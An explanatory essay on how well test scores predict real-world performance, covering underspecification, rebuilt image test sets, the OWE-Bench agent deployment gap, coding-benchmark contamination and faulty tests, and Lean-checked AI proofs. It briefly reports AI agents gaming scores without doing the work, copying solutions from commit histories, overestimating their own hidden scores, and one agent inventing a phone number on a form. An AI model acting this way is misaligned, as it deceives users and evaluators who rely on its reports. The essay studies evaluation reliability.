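For image recognition, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so they appeared interchangeable. The researchers then tested them on damaged versions of the same photographs. On heavily pixelated ones, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the damaged ones.

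The size of this effect varied a good deal. When the researchers changed the brightness of the photographs, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. On ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, it was 0.2 points, about twice the figure for ordinary ImageNet pictures. But any two copies gave different answers for about half of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 16% of the ImageNet ones. Copies with nearly the same accuracy were often right about different pictures.

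The medical case was a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained 10 versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the researchers also tested the versions on photographs from a fifth. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased eye than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Performance varied more between versions on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. A statistical test indicated that the new camera's smaller sample (287 cases, against 3,712 in the ordinary set) was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities on each of the four familiar cameras,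 but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

A similar experiment with 10 versions of a program for skin conditions was less conclusive. Accuracy varied more between versions within particular skin types than it did overall, but only one of the four skin types the researchers checked showed variation that chance did not easily explain (p = 0.03). They call that result exploratory.

Evidence about a model may therefore not apply to its replacement. If a clinic tests a program with its own camera and the developer later retrains the program on the original training data, the new version can score as well as the old one on the developer's test set and still behave differently at the clinic.

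D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves the ordinary score. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. A program that uses the ink may score higher than one that ignores it on held-back photographs from the same clinics. Choosing the program with the highest score would then mean choosing the shortcut, whatever the seed. With underspecification, good and bad models have similar ordinary scores, so developers can't use those scores to tell them apart. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained models to rely on different features of the same data. They concluded that developers cannot use scores on familiar data to select the best model for new conditions without adding a further assumption.

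### Rebuilding two famous test sets

The experiments so far used conditions that researchers had altered on purpose, but in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to keep the conditions the same. They collected new test photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the original sources, following the original instructions for choosing and labeling them as closely as they could, and then ran a decade's worth of existing models on the new sets.

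Every model did worse on the new test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could not account for the ImageNet drop, since the new set had 10,000 pictures and a margin of error of about 1 point.

An obvious suspect was overfitting to the old test sets, which researchers had reused for years. In that case, recent models should have lost the most, because their developers had had the most opportunity to tune them to those particular pictures. The opposite happened. The relation between old and new accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to

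new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%,

so each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet it was worth about 1.1. The ranking of the models also largely survived. Among the CIFAR-10 models that the paper lists, none moved by more than two places. At the very top of the ImageNet ranking, the first model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new pictures. This fits the Kaggle study, which also found little damage from reuse.

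The drops in percentage points understate how much the best models worsened. The top CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell only 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The weakest model's accuracy fell 12.5 points, and its error rate less than doubled.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they traced much of this to one step in the selection. Workers on a crowdsourcing site had picked out pictures of, say, a goldfish from grids of candidates, and the researchers recorded the share of workers who picked each picture. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correctly labeled pictures from the same source. Compared with the old test, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the pictures that workers picked most often, 3.2 points lower on pictures chosen with a looser requirement, and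 11.8 points lower on pictures meant to match the old test. The rule for selecting pictures, a detail few users would ever hear about, therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was flawed. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so a picture that seven of them picked might be a clear one that scored too low by chance or a doubtful one that scored too high. The pool of new candidates contained more doubtful pictures than the original ImageNet, which had already been filtered, so more of the new pictures had scored too high. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, the workers picked the old ones 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for this bias, the researchers estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained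 unexplained.

The correction weakens the claim that models fail on new pictures of exactly the same kind, at least for ImageNet, but it does not make the original scores a better guide to how models will perform in use. A careful team tried to reproduce the ImageNet distribution but unknowingly produced a harder one, and the models lost more than a tenth of their accuracy. A company that installs a system in a new place has usually made much less effort to match the original conditions.

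### Which model is better, and how good it will be

A buyer might want to know which of two models will do better in a new setting, or how often the chosen one will be wrong there. As in Hardt's comparison of CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, the old scores predicted the models' ranking well but their error rates poorly.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern across a wide range of shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. Their scale stretches the extremes, so a rise from 98% to 99% covers more distance than a rise from 50% to 51%. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. R squared was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years. Older methods fell on the same lines as modern networks, and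 training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved models along the line rather than off it.

The theory of learning from different domains does not predict this, because its bounds can guarantee that two accuracies are close but do not explain why the new accuracy would be much lower and still predictable. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise. In their model, each picture has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the two. If the new pictures are harder for every network in the same way, all the networks lose accuracy but keep their order. A shortcut breaks this assumption, because a cow on a beach is much harder for a network that relies on grass than for one that relies on shape.

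A line can also help with the second question, but only after researchers have fitted it to scores on the new test set. They could not have calculated the 1.69 and the 72.7% in the CIFAR-10 formula from the old test set alone, so they had to run models on labeled pictures from the new one. After testing a few models this way, they can estimate another model's score on the new set from its score on the old one, provided that the model falls on the same line. A model trained on extra data from elsewhere may not. On photographs from wildlife cameras, networks that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that had not.

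These lines are consistent with the results for the 50 copies of ResNet-50. The ImageNet models in Recht's study ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, and across that range, models that do better on the old test nearly always do better on the new one. The 50 copies were within a fraction of a percentage point of each other, so a line is little help in predicting which of them will do better on new inputs.

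Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The most striking was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals that models must classify as containing tumor or not. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on images from a new hospital, so the ordinary test score was a poor guide to how a model would perform there.

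Later work found cases where the line slopes downward, so the model with the higher ordinary score does worse on new inputs. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17. They took ten pretrained networks, repeatedly retrained the last layer of each, and recorded accuracy after every pass through the data. In most of the networks, further passes slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern was faint in ordinary models and became obvious only when the researchers added models trained to rely on different features. It disappeared when they kept only the ordinary models with ten passes and plotted all the networks together. They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern by sampling models in roughly that way. They also found downward slopes, to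 varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one set of conditions in which accuracy on new data falls as ordinary accuracy rises. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite pictures in which the region was a misleading clue to the label, and corrupted each label with a probability of one half. The pattern appeared among networks that fit all the corrupted labels perfectly. Without the corrupted labels, or when training stopped before the networks had memorized them, networks with higher ordinary accuracy also did better on new data. In a simpler simulation with some wrong labels, adding training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy on new data. Half is a very high rate of corruption, so the satellite experiment shows how the usual relationship can reverse but doesn't show that it usually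 does.

Researchers still disagree about how well the upward lines show that a high test score will carry over to new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the lines appear because many popular benchmarks contain no shift that would lower the score of a model relying on a shortcut. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched within standard benchmarks and found coherent groups of examples on which the upward pattern does not hold. An average over all the examples can hide these failures. Because the researchers searched for such groups, their result shows that the groups exist, but users would still have to find out whether their own cases resemble them.

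Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy in a new setting without labels from it, for example from how confident the model is or how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed on datasets with strong misleading correlations between groups and labels, where shortcuts are most likely to matter. When the researchers removed those correlations by testing within single categories of pictures, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between about 0.64 and 0.79.

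### When two new tests disagree

Researchers often test a model on one dataset from a different distribution than its training data and treat a good result as a sign that the model generalizes. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on one such test predicts success on another.

The researchers used two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, with up to 32 billion parameters. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and guessing scores 50%. They gave each model a little extra training on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and tested it on seven other collections, then repeated the experiment with a second training collection. The largest OPT model scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, one of the seven, but 49.7% on PAWS, another of the seven, where sentences can share nearly all their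 words and still differ in meaning. The MNLI score on its own would have looked like solid evidence that the model had learned the task.

The tests also disagreed on which model was better, so someone who had run only one of them would have chosen the wrong model for the other. On PAWS, the largest OLMo2 model scored 69.6% and the largest OPT model scored 49.7%. On SciTail, which has sentences about science, the same OPT model scored higher, with 76.8% to OLMo2's 60.7%.

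Good models tend to do well on many tests, and the researchers wanted to remove that effect. At many points during each training run, they measured a model's accuracy on the training task and on all the other tests. They used accuracy on the training task to predict accuracy on each other test, then checked whether a model that beat the prediction on one test also beat it on another. Sometimes it did, but for other pairs of tests, a model that beat one prediction tended to fall short of the other. A pair that moved together in one model could move in opposite directions in another, and larger models did not show a more consistent pattern.

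The study covers a single task, with at most 128 examples of extra training. Its models are far weaker than the strongest current ones, which need their own hidden tests. The researchers also could not rule out contamination. This could have inflated some of the good scores, but it would not explain why a model that scored 86% on one test did no better than guessing on another.

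## Hidden and fresh tests of the strongest current models

The strongest current models do much of their work as agents. A language model receives a goal, runs commands, reads the output and chooses what to try next, sometimes for hours, until it submits a result. For example, a company might give an agent a slow database and some sample queries, and get back a faster database. The model has to handle a task that was not in its training data. The company also needs to know whether the new database will handle next month's queries, which were not among the samples.

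Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, tested how well such work holds up on cases the agent never saw. They built the benchmark at the company Mercor and ran it in November 2026. Experts wrote its 26 tasks, which cover software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing. In one task, the agent designs an electric aircraft. In another, it improves a procedure for designing the concrete frames of multistorey buildings. The agent has 4 to 18 hours, depending on the task.

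Each task comes with material that the agent can use while it works, such as sample queries or example drawings. When the agent submits, the graders freeze its work and score it on hidden cases that it could not inspect or query. The score depends on measurements such as speed, cost or geometric error, and never on another model's opinion. To put all the tasks on one scale, the researchers calculate

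score = (*r* − *b*) ÷ (*c* − *b*),

where *r* is the agent's result, *b* is a baseline, usually the result of the starting solution, and *c* is an estimate of the best result attainable. An agent that gets halfway from the baseline to that estimate scores 50%, and one that makes things worse scores 0%.

Fourteen models attempted every task eight times, for 2,912 attempts in total. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average on the hidden cases, 54.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second with 44.2%.

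### The deployment gap

For 21 of the 26 tasks, the researchers also scored each submission on the provided cases, using the same formula. The deployment gap is the score on the provided cases minus the score on the hidden ones. It averaged about 18 points, with a 95% range of 16.0 to 19.3. Every model had a gap, which was between 10 and 22 points for thirteen of them and 35 points for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

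The starkest failures were in software tasks, where 134 of 896 attempts, about one in seven, produced a program that passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden workloads. A customer could not have used the provided checks to tell these programs from ones that worked.

The researchers then tested whether the models could predict the drop. They gave each model the instructions and log from each of its own runs and asked it to forecast its scores on both sets of cases. The models forecast a gap of only 5.5 points between the two sets. They overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average, and all fourteen erred in that direction. Each model also gave a range that it rated 80% likely to contain the hidden score. The score fell within that range in 55% of runs and below it in 44%, so almost all the misses were overestimates.

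The models made these forecasts after the run, and their judgments during the work might have been different. But 89% of the logs contained an estimate the agent had made during the run, and those estimates were too high by 25 points.

### What makes the gap larger

The size of the gap varied greatly between tasks, as this selection from Cole and colleagues' results shows. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement that someone would get by choosing whichever of eight attempts scored highest on the provided cases.

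| Task | Hidden cases compared with provided ones | Gap in points | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model on chess puzzles | Same kind | 0.1 | 99% |
| Design concrete buildings | Same kind | 3.1 | 74% |
| Shorten a database script | Same kind | 54.3 | 7% |
| Turn drawings into 3D models | Agent has answers to the provided cases | 19.3 | 68% |
| Design an aircraft | Different by design | 13.2 | 83% |
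| Detect faults in machine bearings | Different by design (new machines) | 66.9 | 0% |
| Fill cloud gaps in satellite pictures | Different by design (new regions) | 69.9 | 9% |

On nine of the tasks, the provided and hidden cases came from the same distribution. On five of those nine, the gap between provided and hidden scores was at most 3.1 points, about the same as the gap Roelofs and colleagues found between the public and final rankings on Kaggle. An agent can therefore do well on hidden cases when they resemble the ones it worked with. On two of the other tasks, the hidden scores were slightly higher than the provided ones.

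The database-script task also drew both sets from one distribution, yet its gap was 54 points. In this task, the agent has to replace a long stream of database changes with a shorter script that has the same effect. The researchers read eight attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 and found that it had tested its rules mainly on patterns the rules already handled, never on larger and unfamiliar workloads, and had stopped about an hour early. This is ordinary overfitting, except that the agent fitted a program to the sample cases instead of parameters to training data.

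The two largest gaps come from tasks designed to require a solution to transfer. In the bearing task, the agent builds a fault detector that uses vibrations, and the graders test it on machines that supplied none of the data. Every submission scored perfectly on the provided data, so those scores could not separate good submissions from bad ones. On the two transfer tasks, the models allowed for a drop of only 15 to 18 points and forecast hidden scores between 75% and 82%. The actual scores were between 24% and 33%. The average gap over the other 19 tasks is 12.3 points, which is probably the fairer figure for someone whose new cases are meant to be of the same general kind as the old ones.

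Some agents also fit their work to the provided cases more closely than others. In two of the three tasks on 3D models, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first of the fourteen AI models on the example parts, but seventh and eighth on the hidden parts. Its best attempt at the drawing task rebuilt a sample flange and a sample bracket exactly. On a similar hidden flange and bracket, it scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1, because it missed details that the samples had not required. If the benchmark had graded the models on the provided cases, Argon would have ranked fifth overall instead of eighth. Cole and colleagues suggest this might result from training that rewards a model for passing visible tests, but they have not tested the idea.

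Deliberate cheating explains little of the gap. Reviewers read the log of every attempt and found that in 38 of them (1.3%) the agent had tried to raise its score without doing the engineering.

### Why more checking did not help

The researchers tested an obvious remedy, telling the agent to check its work more carefully, on 192 finished submissions by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The submissions came from two tasks, the concrete buildings and one about arranging a program's functions in memory. The researchers gave each submission to two new runs of the same model, each with one more hour to work on it. They asked one run only to improve the submission. They also told the other to compare each change with the existing submission on the provided cases, to hold some of those cases back where it could, and to keep the original if nothing did better.

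Agents given the longer instructions were more cautious, returning the submission unchanged in 18% of runs, against 3% with the shorter instructions. But average hidden scores differed by only 0.1 points, with a 95% range from 1.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. The cautious agents made harmful changes slightly less often (23% of runs against 25%), but they also made helpful changes much less often (35% against 54%).

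In 92 of the 384 continued runs, the submission got worse on the hidden cases. In 80 of those 92, its score on the provided cases held steady or rose, so an agent that checked the change against the provided cases would have seen no reason to reject it. In about half of all the logs, the agents noted a risk that their work would not generalize, but the forecasts for those runs were as overoptimistic as the rest.

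Checks against the provided cases still have some value. The researchers tested 16 of GPT-6.1 Sol's programs for turning drawings and scans into 3D models. Each program compared its output with the input and corrected the output. When the researchers disabled that comparison, scores fell by about 26 points on the hidden cases and about 47 on the provided ones. The comparison had helped on both, but more on the provided cases, where the agent could see the result.

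In seven tasks where the provided cases were a poor guide, the researchers also looked at what one model's attempts had left untested. In five, the main failure was that the agent did not run a test it could have run. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, had to speed up an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. It added shortcuts for individual practice programs and measured speed only on those. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote a whole data table at every update and never tried an unusually large first batch at full size. Better checking would have meant inventing new cases like those a user might bring, which neither set of instructions supplied.

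### What the provided cases could predict

Scores on the provided cases were much better for identifying the best attempt than for measuring how good it was. Averaged over models and tasks, an attempt picked at random scored 25.8% on the hidden cases. Picking the best of eight by its score on the provided cases raised this to 32.2%, about half of the way to the 38.0% possible by picking on the hidden scores themselves. The fourteen models ranked nearly the same on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Similarly, every network was less accurate on the rebuilt image test sets, but the order mostly stayed the same.

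Across the 21 tasks, the more the provided cases overstated the hidden score, the smaller the share of the possible improvement they recovered (rank correlation −0.81).

The researchers selected hard tasks, rejecting any version on which a leading model got, on average, two-thirds of the way to the estimated best result. They accepted 26 of about 400 tasks that had passed automated checks. The 54.6% figure therefore doesn't estimate how well Claude Fable 5.2 does on ordinary engineering work. Models of this generation have also solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Selecting for low hidden scores may also have favored tasks with large gaps, so the 18-point gap could be larger than usual. The tasks were also simulations, and success in a simulator is only indirect evidence about a real aircraft.

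### Contamination

The OWE-Bench tasks were too new for the models to have trained on them. A high score on an older public test may come partly from memory, which researchers can check by writing new questions of the same kind. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a set of about a thousand arithmetic word problems modeled on a popular older set called GSM8K. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did nearly as well as on the old ones. Arithmetic at that level no longer challenges leading models, and the debate over memorization has moved to programming tests.

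For much of 2024 and 2025, the standard programming test was SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix. It then changes the code, and passes if the new code satisfies tests it never sees. But the projects are public, so anyone who collects code from the web to train a model may also collect the original fixes and their tests.

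OpenAI released the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to elicit memorized material about that task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A separate model checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed the answers. The three tested models each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the report for some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash did so, down to the line numbers of the change, from a question that contained only the task's identification number.

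Such memories can raise a score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting named "edit_only", which the report does not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added a setting with that name around version 4.1. A programmer who had never seen the later version would have had to guess the name.

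OpenAI published examples instead of a count, so its audit doesn't show how much of a typical score came from memory. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that people often merge questions about contamination that need different evidence, such as whether a model had access to a solution, whether it memorized the solution, and whether it needed the solution to complete the task. The paper found that SWE-bench Verified was broadly open to contamination, but it could confirm fewer actual incidents. It also discusses a study in which models were much better at naming the file to change for the benchmark's tasks than for tasks from elsewhere. Memory could explain the difference, but so could the fact that experts chose the benchmark's tasks for their clear descriptions.

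*BenchChecker* (2026) tried to measure the effect by recalculating the scores of the ten leading entries without the cases it had identified as contaminated. Scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, another set of bug-fixing tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, all ten entries lost more than a fifth of their score on harder bugs, rated at one to four hours of work, and less than a tenth on quicker ones. These figures are rough, because leaving cases out also changes the mix of tasks. They suggest that memory inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified but did not account for most of each score.

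### When the test is wrong

OpenAI's audit also found many faulty tests. It reported serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, out of 500 in the benchmark. The auditors had picked those 138 because an earlier model, o3, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that about 82 tasks were flawed, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The other 362 tasks may contain more flaws, but probably at a lower rate, since o3 usually passed them. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and gives its own earlier estimate of a 5 to 10% error rate.

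Most of the flaws the auditors found make models look worse than they are. In 35.5% of the examined tasks, the tests require a detail that the report doesn't mention. One task is to make a tool read a certain kind of annotation, but its tests call a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that aren't in the report. The report for one task describes a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three, so models often fixed that error and failed on the other two.

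A model that solved every other task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score was then 80.9%, which left almost no room for improvement through skill alone. Memorization could still raise scores, because a model that has memorized the name "get_annotation" passes a task that a more skilled model may fail. At that level, a higher score could reflect either better programming skill or more memorization.

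Tests can also be too easy. *SWE-ABS* (2026) collected 11,041 patches (code changes) from the 30 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified and ran them against stronger tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, about one in five, that the original tests had accepted. In one task, a program has to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. With the stronger tests, the top entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

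When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. The next day, a programmer posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, after checking 100 random tasks with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Many of the tests barely examined the feature they were for. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the project's developers had originally made the rule "is not one of" do the same as "is one of". They later fixed this, but the benchmark used tests from before the fix, so a correct program would fail.

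OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. In a separate review, engineers working five to a task classed 249 as broken. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

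The best models' pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to lenient tests, and others to the model guessing or remembering the expected details. OpenAI had found less contamination here than in SWE-bench Verified. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes (commit histories), which a model can do without having trained on the answers. Epoch AI guards against such copying in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history and cutting off network access.

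### Passing tests and satisfying the people in charge

Even a correct test of whether code works leaves out much of what its users need. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether a change is readable, fits the rest of the code, and avoids touching anything it should not. Lu, Pan and colleagues cite experiments by the evaluation group METR in which high-scoring models often wrote patches that maintainers would not have accepted.

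*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether coding agents' solutions meet the requirements of project maintainers. It comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what they would require before accepting a solution. Some requirements are blockers, and a solution that misses one scores zero. The rest add to the score according to their weight. Ordinary tests check most of the correctness requirements, and a language model judges style against the maintainer's written criteria. The agent must also write tests, which the graders run on the original, unfixed code. These tests should fail there, because a test that passes on the broken code would not have detected the fault. Cognition keeps the tasks private to limit contamination.

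One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output is identical today, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of a long warning will go there. The maintainer had made this flaw a reason to reject the code.

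Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has more demanding tasks than its predecessor, version 1.1, and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a report describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighboring part, the agent should fix both. Cognition ran eight models on both versions. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%. The others fell much further. SWE-2, which had been third with 50.0%, dropped to sixth with 23.9%. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

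Version 2.0 is harder as well as newer, so these drops should not be read as a deployment gap. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. The comparison does show that models within a few points of each other on one test can be far apart on a more demanding one. Grok 4.7 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 7 points on version 1.1 and by 17 on version 2.0. The scores estimate what maintainers would decide, using criteria those maintainers wrote in advance. They are not acceptance rates, because they average partial credit and no maintainer reviews each submission.

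### Trials in the real world

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that even better benchmarks have limits as measures of capability. If a task is specified precisely enough to grade automatically, developers can also train models on it or on close copies. A model may then succeed because it has practised that kind of task, and do worse at ordinary work, where nobody has spelled out what counts as finished. Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. An agent may fail because a website requires users to prove they are human, or because the testers could afford only a small budget for each of several hundred attempts.

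In May 2026, Kapoor and colleagues proposed adding "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and read the log of what it did. Earlier examples include an agent that ran a small office shop with real customers and money. OWE-Bench uses the term "open world" more narrowly, and its aircraft fly only in a simulator.

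For their own first trial, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. It took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four of these interventions were unavoidable because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth came when the agent lost track of login details it had already received. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on having the agent keep checking whether Apple had answered.

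The log also showed that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked the researchers for help with other missing information. A pass-or-fail result would have hidden this. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshots had visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers approved the app with all these faults, so approval by a real organization can be as lenient as a poor software test.

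Kapoor and colleagues present such trials as a complement to benchmarks. A single run cannot rank models, because two runs of the same model may differ more than two models do. Other researchers also can't repeat it exactly. It is useful as an early warning that something has become possible, in this case that people might soon flood the App Store with agent-made apps. It provides very little information about how often an agent would succeed. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, one success in one attempt rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%.

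## Whether broader training and greater capability remove the problem

Most of the image and medical programs in the earlier experiments learned one task from one collection of examples, so inputs from a new camera or hospital could easily differ from those examples. Current language models train on a large part of the public web, along with books and code, and have helped solve problems that no person had solved. A buyer might reasonably wonder whether such a model still needs testing on each new kind of input.

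### The case for breadth and capability

Broader training means that fewer inputs are new to the system. In an earlier example, a system got 99% of familiar inputs right but only 50% of a new kind that made up 10% of use, so its overall accuracy was 94.1%. If broader training makes most of those inputs familiar and leaves only 1% of use new, accuracy rises to about 98.5%, even if the system is no better at the inputs that remain new. The divergence term in the bound on error in a new setting would also shrink.

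CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, gave strong early evidence that broader training helps models handle new inputs. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and it could sort pictures into classes that users described in words, without further training. OpenAI compared it with a standard network trained on ImageNet, and both classified 76.2% of the ordinary ImageNet test pictures correctly. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, CLIP scored 70.1% and the standard network 64.3%. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions, CLIP scored 72.3% and the standard network 32.6%.

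A newer argument is that greater capability removes the problem. A model cannot have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems, all produced by an internal model. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard method of approximation is intractably hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history.

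The Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof while working with the company's model Claude.

These results show that models can succeed well beyond the examples they trained on, though they may still use some familiar methods. One of OpenAI's papers, which proves a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, as *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes. But the proof was new, and much of what mathematicians do is combine known methods in new ways.

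A model's ability to help prove the Riemann hypothesis is not enough to show that it can reliably read an invoice, because mathematicians did not rely on the model's record when they accepted the proofs.

### Where trust in the proofs comes from

Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. At first, this check was nearly the only evidence that the Unique Games proof was correct. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the new proofs had been understood by a human yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, said that the Unique Games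 proof read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Within a day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they established:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
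2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran many of these checks with Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, but the verdicts came from the checking programs. One of them went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that such checking is a much more stringent test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing.

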